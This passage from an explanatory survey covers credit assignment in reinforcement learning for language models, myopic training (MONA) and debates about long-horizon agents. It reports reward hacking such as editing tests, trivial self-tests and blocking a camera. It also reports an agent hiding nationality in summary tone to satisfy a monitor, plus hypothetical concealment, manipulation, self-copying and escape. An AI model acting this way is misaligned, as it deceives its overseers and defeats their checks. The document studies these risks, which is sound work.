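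These faults matter less over many samples. A step that makes no difference appears in both right and wrong answers, so its gains and losses tend to cancel. This is probably why GRPO works as well as it does on single answers, where it was still the standard method in 2026. Long agent tasks provide fewer samples and contain many more steps. Zhang estimates that the signal-to-noise ratio for each action is roughly a hundred times lower in a task with a hundred turns than in a task with one. The survey also cites agents that ended up repeating themselves when trained this way.

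### Redistributing the reward

Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues introduced *RUDDER*, a method for spreading delayed reward over earlier steps, in 2018, before anyone trained language models this way. They argued that neither classical approach copes with long delays. Monte Carlo estimates become too noisy because a delayed reward can affect exponentially many states, and TD learning needs a number of updates that grows exponentially with the delay.

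How bad the problem is for TD depends on the step sizes. Along a fixed path, with step sizes of 1/n, each extra step of delay multiplies the number of episodes needed by about 2.7. With a constant step size of 0.1, each extra step adds only about ten episodes. Even then, a delay of 23,000 tokens would require about 230,000 episodes along the same path, and a language model hardly ever follows the same path twice.

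RUDDER trains a neural network to predict the final return from the sequence so far, and replaces the delayed reward with the change in that prediction at each step. If the prediction starts at 0.2 and moves to 0.2, 0.7, 0.6 and 1.0, the four steps receive 0, 0.5, −0.1 and 0.4. Together with the initial 0.2, these add up to the actual return of 1. Because the total for each episode stays the same, the best policy does too, even if the predictions are poor. If the predictions are perfect, each step's reward reflects its whole contribution to the return, and the agent can learn an action's value by averaging the immediate rewards.

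Potential-based shaping also preserves the best policy, but it keeps the delayed reward and adds other rewards to it. On artificial tasks with long delays, RUDDER learned exponentially faster than TD(λ) and shaping. It also improved PPO's scores on Atari games, most clearly where rewards were delayed. Arjona-Medina and colleagues designed the artificial tasks around the problem that RUDDER solves, so those tasks suited it.

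With γ = 1 and no reward until the end, RUDDER's credit for a step is the change in predicted success. Most later methods for language models use the same quantity and differ in how they predict success.

### Sampled continuations

Kazemnejad and colleagues predicted the reward by running the model from partway through an answer. A language model can resume from any point if a program feeds the unfinished text back to it, whereas a robot can't easily return to the middle of a task. Their method, VinePPO, samples nine continuations from the start of each reasoning step and uses the share that succeed as the value. If three of nine succeed from the start of a step and six of nine from its end, every token in the step gets an advantage of +0.33.

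Nine samples give only a rough estimate of the chance of success. If the true chance is about 50% both before and after a step, the difference between the two estimates has a standard deviation of about 0.24, while most steps barely change the true chance. But this noise averages out over training, unlike the errors of a biased critic.

VinePPO beat PPO, GRPO and several simpler methods on two sets of mathematics problems. Each round of training took up to twice as long as PPO's for a model with seven billion parameters, and up to five times as long for one with 1.1 billion. VinePPO still matched PPO's best accuracy in about two thirds of the time for the larger model and one third for the smaller. The settings had been tuned for PPO, so they didn't favour VinePPO. The method is harder to use with agents, because feeding the text back to the model doesn't restore a database that the agent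 has changed or recall an email it has sent.

### Rewards for steps

Developers can also train a model to score each step of an answer. People can label the steps, or a program can label them by sampling continuations, as VinePPO does. *DeepSeekMath* describes a version of GRPO in which each token's advantage is the sum of the standardised scores for its own step and all later steps.

Adding up the scores for each step creates an incentive to pad answers. An answer with nine safe steps scoring 0.9 each and one disastrous step scoring 0.1 totals 8.2, while a sound answer of five steps at 0.9 totals 4.5. Zhang describes a 2025 method called PURE that values a state by the lowest score among its future steps instead of the sum of their scores. The padded answer is then worth 0.1 and the sound one 0.9. This stops good steps from outweighing a bad one, but it doesn't help if the scoring model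 gives the bad step a high score.

When people label the steps, step scores add their judgement of the reasoning to the reward, whereas RUDDER and VinePPO only redistribute the reward for the outcome. OpenAI's *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) argues that such scores are inherently safer because they reward reasoning that people endorse, while a model rewarded only for outcomes may learn to exploit the reward. They also performed better in mathematics, but the paper notes that nobody knew how far that result would extend to other subjects.

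### Learning values from other attempts

A critic with accurate values for every token would make it unnecessary to sample continuations. Manvi, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Level Credit Assignment via In-Context Value Learning*, argue that ordinary critics fail because they have too little information. Given only an unfinished answer, a critic has to infer the right answer and predict how this particular model is likely to continue.

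Their critic is a language model that also receives other answers to the same question, each marked right or wrong. The average of those marks is a good estimate of the value at the start of an answer. Later in the answer, the critic can compare the text so far with attempts that took a similar approach and use their marks to refine the estimate. The policy never receives the other answers or their marks, so it can work without them after training.

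The critic must not receive the answer it is judging. When Manvi and colleagues gave it that answer and its mark, it reached zero training error by outputting that mark at every token. Its values therefore never changed between tokens and didn't show which tokens mattered. Giving a critic only the correct solution helped less than giving it other attempts, presumably because the solution doesn't show how the model tends to go wrong.

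To test the values, the researchers took nine points in each of 16 answers and estimated the true chance of success at each point from eight continuations. The ordinary critic's average squared error was 0.17 in the first third of an answer, 0.29 in the middle and 0.05 at the end. When the critic could see the other attempts, the errors were 0.08, 0.12 and 0.02. The improvement is large, though the sample of answers is small and eight continuations give only a rough estimate of the true chance. Each doubling of the number of attempts cut the critic's prediction loss by about 10%.

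In one example, the model gave a wrong answer to a problem about packing squares, then corrected it. The critic's value rose after the correction. In another example, the model used a wrong formula, and the value dropped as soon as the formula appeared, before the final answer.

The researchers then trained a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, on 1,024 answers and compared methods. The figures are percentages of problems solved.

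| Method | AIME 2025 | AMC 2023 | MATH 500 | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 9.5 | 45.6 | 72.4 | 80.9 |
| GRPO | 19.0 | 58.1 | 79.6 | 85.0 |
| PPO, ordinary critic, λ = 0.99 | 17.3 | 55.1 | 78.9 | 83.8 |
| PPO, ordinary critic, λ = 0 | 11.5 | 47.8 | 71.5 | 80.4 |
| PPO, in-context critic, λ = 0.99 | 16.6 | 57.4 | 79.8 | 83.5 |
| PPO, in-context critic, λ = 0 | 29.3 | 70.3 | 84.7 | 86.9 |

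At λ = 0, the advantage of a token is the change in value that it causes. This setting gave the best result on every test with the in-context critic, but removed nearly all the benefit of training with the ordinary one. At λ = 0.99, the in-context critic made little difference. Manvi and colleagues attribute this to a high λ relying on the final outcome and ignoring the detail in the values. That can't be the whole explanation, because a TD error 1,000 tokens ahead has a weight of only 0.00004 at λ = 0.99. In a long answer, this setting in effect spreads the credit over roughly the next hundred tokens.

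The comparison somewhat favors the new method. Each of the 1,024 answers came from a larger group of attempts at the same question, which the critic could draw on. The experiment also used one small model, only mathematics, and a critic that stayed fixed while the policy learned. In ordinary training, the critic has to keep adjusting as the policy changes. Still, the results show that critics in language models aren't inherently weak, and that the 1988 idea of learning from the next prediction can work at the level of single tokens.

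### When the record cannot reveal the credit

All these methods assume that the record of a task contains enough information to work out what each step did. Zhang proves that it may not reveal even whether a step helped or hurt. Imagine an agent that restarts a server in half its runs and leaves it alone in the other half. The written record before that choice is always the same, and the task always succeeds. Two quite different situations could produce these records:

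- The agent restarted the server only when it was stuck, and the task would otherwise have failed. In the other runs, a restart would have made no difference.
- The agent left the server alone only when a restart would have ruined the task. In the other runs, the restart was unnecessary but harmless.

On average, restarting raises the chance of success by 50 percentage points in the first case and lowers it by 50 percentage points in the second. No method that uses only the text, the action and the outcome can distinguish the two cases.

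The proof depends on the agent's choice being linked to something missing from the record, such as an image that nobody saved. If the record holds everything that influenced the choice, any remaining variation in the choice is random, and enough repetitions would reveal the action's average effect, as in a medical trial. A more reliable way to measure the effect is to restore the exact situation, try both actions and continue each time under the same rules. Zhang proves that the average difference in outcomes is then an unbiased measure of the effect. A critic's estimate is only a prediction unless someone checks it against such an experiment.

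### Finer credit and misconduct

Better credit assignment makes a model learn faster from whatever reward it has, including a bad one. Suppose a coding model passes its tests 25% of the time by honest work, but in one attempt it edits the tests, which guarantees a pass. With a baseline of 0.25 and no further scaling, equal credit gives +0.75 to every token of that attempt. An accurate critic gives +0.75 to the edit and about zero to everything else. The push towards cheating is equally strong in both cases, but the critic reduces the noise from the other tokens, so the model would probably learn to cheat from fewer examples.

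Equal credit neither encourages nor discourages, on average, misconduct that doesn't affect the result. If the model copies a user's private file while it works, the copying gets +0.75 when the tests pass and −0.25 when they fail, which averages zero because three attempts in four fail. But a rare action may occur only a few times in training, and whether the model then does it more often depends on luck. An accurate critic gives the copying zero credit every time, which removes the luck but still doesn't discourage the copying.

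Finer credit would help most when somebody has detected the misconduct and the reward includes a penalty for it. *SafeBranch* (2026), a paper on agents that act in physical surroundings, observes that success depends on a whole task but safety often depends on a few decisions within it. A penalty spread over 131,000 tokens would discourage dozens of good decisions along with the bad one. *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) similarly finds that when models are trained to refuse harmful requests, tokens that have little to do with the choice to comply or refuse dilute the most important part of the signal.

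An accurate critic can also undermine oversight. If a model breaks a rule and then hides the evidence, hiding it lowers the expected penalty, so the critic gives that step positive credit. Giving each step its own reward could avoid this if the person or program scoring the steps recognises the concealment and training doesn't also credit the step for the penalty it avoids later. The second condition is one reason to limit how far ahead training counts rewards.

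## Limiting how far ahead training looks, from 2024

Temporal-difference learning gives early actions credit for rewards that arrive much later, so training can reinforce a bad plan even when each of its steps looks harmless. Suppose a coding agent writes tests for a program, then writes the program, and earns a reward for every test that passes. If the test-writing step gets credit for that reward, the agent learns to write tests that almost any program would pass. An overseer who checks the two steps separately may find nothing to penalise, because the tests may all be correct and the program passes them.

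Since 2024 some researchers have argued for cutting this flow of credit short, either by law or in the training algorithm.

### A ban on capable long-term planners

Michael Cohen argued in 2022 that sufficiently capable agents would interfere with their own reward, and he later helped develop a policy in response to that concern. In *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (2024), Cohen, Kolt and colleagues argue that agents trained to maximise reward over a long period have an incentive to deceive people and escape their control, as does any other agent that plans far ahead. The horizon matters because taking control means giving up something now for a later gain. In Cohen's earlier camera example, a higher discount factor made interfering worthwhile on much weaker evidence.

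Cohen and colleagues also think tests are unlikely to expose the danger, presumably because an agent that can plan around its overseers can behave well until a test is over. They would therefore forbid developers to build sufficiently capable long-term planners, strictly control the resources needed to build them, and make reporting mandatory.

The argument relies on the assumptions of the 2022 paper, including the disputed one that a trained agent will pursue reward at all. The proposal also needs a way to identify which systems it covers. A regulator can read the discount factor in a training program, but a language model may have learned long-range planning from human text before anyone gave it a reward. *Science* published the proposal in 2024, and *AI agents should be regulated based on autonomous action sequences* (2025) put forward a rival criterion, the sequences of actions an agent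 carries out on its own. Those are easier to observe from outside, though a long run of unsupervised actions doesn't always serve a long-term plan. A ban would also be expensive, because developers already train agents on very long tasks and much of the demand for agents is for such work.

### The MONA objective

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to train agents for long tasks without passing reward back from later steps to earlier ones. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Most of the paper's examples concern what the researchers call *multi-step reward hacking*, in which an agent can get undeserved reward only by combining two or more steps.

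In each state, ordinary training favours the action that maximises

r(s, a) + γ × (expected value of the next state)

whereas MONA favours the action that maximises

r(s, a) + approval(s, a)

The approval is an overseer's forecast of how useful the action will be later. Setting γ to 0 would remove the second term without replacing it. The fisher from the earlier example would then always sell to the dealer for 1, because carrying the catch to market earns nothing on that step. An overseer who knows the market can give an approval of 1.72 for carrying the catch there, which is that action's true discounted value, and the fisher then goes to market.

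Suppose the ledger where the fisher can write a 10 is kept in a back room. Ordinary training credits the walk to the back room with the 10 that follows it. Under MONA, the fisher receives only the overseer's approval for the walk, which is zero because the overseer sees no use in going there. A fisher who wandered in by accident would still learn to write the 10, because that takes a single step.

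Approval works like reward shaping, except that it is meant to change which behaviour is best. If approval equals the value of the next state under an expert's policy π, MONA selects the action with the largest Q^π, and Farquhar and colleagues prove that the resulting policy is at least as good as the expert's. MONA finds the best policy if approval equals the next state's value under that policy.

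The approval must not depend on what actually happened after the action, because an overseer who waits for the final reward and gives it as approval has recreated ordinary reinforcement learning.

### Tests, loans and a blocked camera

The researchers compared MONA with ordinary training in three environments, giving both methods the same feedback and changing only how far rewards travelled back.

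In the first task, test writing, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then a solution. Another copy of the model scored the tests for correctness but not for how much of the problem they covered, and the solution's reward was the share of the agent's own tests that it passed. Gemini was already good at such problems, so the researchers told it to act as a bad programmer to leave room for improvement during training. This instruction may also have affected what it explored.

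Test quality counted for a tenth as much as passing. If careful tests led to a pass rate of 60% and trivial ones to 100%, and both got full marks for correctness, ordinary training would compare returns of 0.7 and 1.1. MONA would compare 0.1 with 0.1 at the first step, so training would not favor the trivial tests. The results of ten runs of each method roughly matched this. After about 500 training steps, an ordinary agent asked to sort a list wrote the same test ten times, using a list already in order, and returned its input unchanged. Ordinary agents earned more reward than MONA agents but did worse on held-out tests. MONA agents also tried easy tests during training, but training did not reinforce this.

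In the second environment, the model summarised a loan application and then accepted or rejected it from the summary alone. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the summary. The researchers built the data so that nationality predicted the "correct" decision every time (accept the Welsh, reject the English), while the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A correct decision earned +1 and a wrong one −1, so an agent that ignored nationality could average at most 0.4.

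MONA reached about that level. Ordinary training went well above it with almost no penalties from the monitor, because the agent had learned to hide nationality in the tone of the summary, describing the same finances more doubtfully when the applicant was English. When the researchers swapped the nationalities and changed nothing else, the ordinary agent's score fell sharply and MONA's stayed the same.

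An accident in the experiment suggests that the monitor did not teach the agent to hide what it was doing. In one version, the researchers got a sign wrong and rewarded mentions of nationality, but the agent still conveyed nationality through tone. It seems to have been disinclined to mention nationality from the start. The experiment still shows that an agent can completely satisfy a monitor while doing what the monitor is there to prevent.

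The third environment, Camera Dropbox, is a four-by-four grid with two boxes and a hole. The agent earns 1 for each box it pushes into the hole and loses 0.01 per step. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in, so the agent is supposed to deliver one. If it first pushes a box in front of the camera, it can deliver both. The researchers used value iteration, which makes the horizon easy to vary because each sweep extends it by one step. With one sweep, which is MONA, the agent delivered a single box. With enough sweeps, it blocked the camera. With noise added to the approval, the agent needed a somewhat longer horizon to do the task well, but even with a lot of noise, there was a horizon at which it did so without blocking the camera.

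In another run on this grid, MONA training started from a policy that always blocked the camera, and the agent unlearned this behavior. This is useful evidence that the method changes the incentive to block the camera and doesn't just steer exploration away from doing so.

A fourth environment, in which two agents bid against each other in auctions, gave inconclusive results. The researchers expected ordinary training to produce collusion. The agents experimented with signalling through their bids but always went back to competing.

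### Who supplies the approval

All these results depend on where the approval comes from. In the loan task, the researchers replaced the forecast with a simulation. A frozen copy of the model made the decision, and the reward for that decision became the approval for the summary. The agent again hid signals of nationality in its summaries, because it learned to write summaries that swayed the frozen copy. A prediction market could fail in the same way if traders noticed the hidden signal and bet on a high reward.

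The original camera grid experiments used a perfect overseer, calculated from the intended behaviour. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, replaced it with simple classifiers trained on examples to predict intended and hacked behaviour. The first two rows below come from the original experiments with a neural network, and the last is Heath's best run with a learned overseer.

| Training | Blocked the camera and scored twice | Did the task as intended |
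|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA, perfect approval | 0% | 99.9% |
| MONA, learned approval | 0% | 11.9% |

The zero in the last row is weak evidence of safety, because an agent that fails at nearly everything has little opportunity to cheat. Heath also trained for at most 3,072 steps, mostly with one run per setting, compared with about a million steps in the original. Longer training might produce a competent agent or bring the cheating back.

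Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge MONA's drawbacks. In 2016 DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol partly through a move that experts took for a blunder. An agent trained with MONA would probably never learn such a move, because no overseer would have approved it. MONA also doesn't prevent cheating within a single step, such as flattering a user or copying the expected test answers into a program. The designer can make the steps smaller, but has to judge how much harm an agent could do in one of them. The researchers recommend better monitoring for present systems and propose MONA for future agents whose plans people can't follow.

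An intermediate version counts real rewards for a fixed number of steps and then uses approval. Unlike a discount factor, it gives no direct weight to rewards beyond the cut-off. But a longer horizon isn't reliably better, even at earning reward. In one small example, an agent that looks one step ahead happens to take a path worth 91, while an agent that looks two steps ahead takes a path worth −91.

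### Whether short-sighted training stays short-sighted

MONA removes an incentive to plan, but the agent may still plan, just as a model trained only to predict the next word still writes coherent paragraphs.

David Krueger and colleagues had found in 2020 that learners with γ = 0 can still end up sacrificing present reward for future reward. They gave learners a repeated choice in which cooperating lowered the present reward but raised the next one. A learner with γ = 0 should never cooperate, but cooperation could spread when the researchers added an outer layer of training that periodically replaced the weaker learners with copies of those that had earned more. Each learner's own updates still ignored future rewards, but the outer layer selected learners by the rewards they had accumulated over many steps. Q-learning with γ = 0 sometimes led to cooperation even without the outer layer.

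Their remedy was to keep moving the learners between copies of the environment, so that none of them inherited the consequences of its own actions. This is simple in a simulator but much harder with, for example, a recommendation system and its regular users. The result matters for MONA because developers routinely train several versions of a model and keep the one that does best. Judging the versions by final results on long tasks brings back some of the pressure that MONA removes. In Langlois and Everitt's experiment, evolution strategies, which also select on total reward, produced the policy that behaved well only under simulation.

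### The case for longer horizons

David Silver, who led the AlphaGo project, and Richard Sutton favor the opposite approach. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), they argue that learning from human data can't take AI far beyond what people already know. They give AlphaProof as an example of an alternative. This mathematics program started with about a hundred thousand formal proofs written by people and generated a hundred million more by trial and error.

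The essay proposes agents that learn from a single stream of experience lasting months or years. For example, a health assistant might follow a user's sleep and exercise, and accept a worse week in exchange for a better year. Such a stream never reaches a final outcome, so the agent would need value functions that learn from incomplete sequences. Temporal-difference learning was designed for this problem. Errors that build up over long horizons are an obvious obstacle, and the essay leaves the methods for future work.

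Rewards would come from measurements such as heart rate, exam results or carbon dioxide levels. Silver and Sutton object to what they call "human prejudgement", in which a person scores an action before seeing its consequences, because the agent can't then discover a strategy that the person underrates. MONA's approval is this kind of judgement. MONA can improve on an expert, so the limit on what the agent can achieve isn't quite as low as they suggest, but it excludes plans whose value nobody can foresee.

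To keep such agents under people's direction, Silver and Sutton sketch a reward function that is itself a neural network. If a user asks to get fitter, for example, the network combines heart rate, sleep and steps taken into a reward, then adjusts the combination according to how satisfied the user reports being. If the agent starts pursuing a measurement in a way that hurts people, their complaints should change the reward before it does much harm. Silver and Sutton admit that people have fewer chances to intervene when an agent runs autonomously for a long time, and that perfect alignment is not guaranteed. They also see a safety benefit in an agent that could learn to work around faulty hardware, but the work on interruption found that an agent may learn to get round an off-switch in the same way.

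### Byrnes's reply

Steven Byrnes, who researches the alignment of this type of agent, agrees that powerful AI will probably learn this way. But Byrnes (2025), in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, argues that the plan for the rewards would fail. An agent rewarded for steps on a fitness tracker could attach the tracker to a paint shaker or force the user to exercise. One rewarded for Spanish exam results could bribe the examiner. Adding the user's satisfaction to the reward doesn't help, because the agent can also pressure or manipulate the user into reporting it. Choosing among a hundred measurements doesn't help either if every combination rewards something dangerous when a capable agent pursues it.

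Developers fix agents today by correcting the reward afterwards, and he expects this to keep working for some time. It stops working once an agent can foresee the correction and plan around it. He adds that an agent that plans with a learned value function may carry out a bad plan before any reward arrives to correct that function. If the plan was to copy itself elsewhere, the correction comes too late. This part of his case doesn't depend on whether the agent pursues reward for its own sake.

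Short-term rewards would reduce the danger, but Byrnes considers MONA too limiting and thinks that really general AI probably needs long-term goals. He therefore agrees with Silver and Sutton about the need for such goals, but disagrees with them about whether anyone knows how to make agents that have them safe.

The best answer to Byrnes came from a reader of his essay, who argued that reward hacking also makes agents less useful. An AI researcher that writes impressive papers with false results is useless to its owner, so companies may have to solve much of the problem before agents become dangerous. Byrnes replied that the owner could press a reward button once a job had clearly worked, for example when the money was in the bank. That would train a profitable agent without giving it any concern for people, and it would work until the agent could seize the button. The reader doubted that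 anyone could automate much work while people still had to check every result. The button seems workable for jobs with a clear outcome, and that is enough to undermine the hope that commercial pressure alone will solve the problem. It would be much less useful for safety research, where, as Byrnes notes, wrong arguments often persuade experts.

Byrnes's forecast that such an agent would almost certainly be callous is harder to assess. It concerns systems that get nearly all their behaviour from reinforcement learning, and he accepts that language models pick up some decency from human text. Silver and Sutton's agents might start from such a model, as AlphaProof started from human proofs, but nobody knows how much of that decency would remain after years of training on other rewards. Byrnes has the stronger argument on the narrower question of the reward function. Silver said in an interview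 that he doesn't claim to have the answers and that an enormous amount of research remains.

### The programme in late 2026

Both men now run companies built on the idea. Silver's company, Ineffable Intelligence in London, aims to reach superintelligence with the methods behind DeepMind's game-playing programs. In June it chose Google Cloud to supply Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips, according to *AlphaGo's David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud* (Stanciuc, 2026). *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders," hiring veterans from Google DeepMind* (Kahn, 2026) reported in September that the company was valued at $5 billion.

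Sutton left John Carmack's company Keen in July to start Oak Lab with his former student Khurram Javed. *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab* (Constantin, 2026) describes the aim as an AI that learns in real time on about 20 watts. One obstacle is that neural networks tend to lose old skills as they learn new ones, which would cripple an agent that never stops learning. Sutton calls this "totally curable" in Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* (2026). The announcements so far concern money, chips and staff, so they don't yet show that an agent can learn from years of experience, or that its users could correct its reward as it learns.
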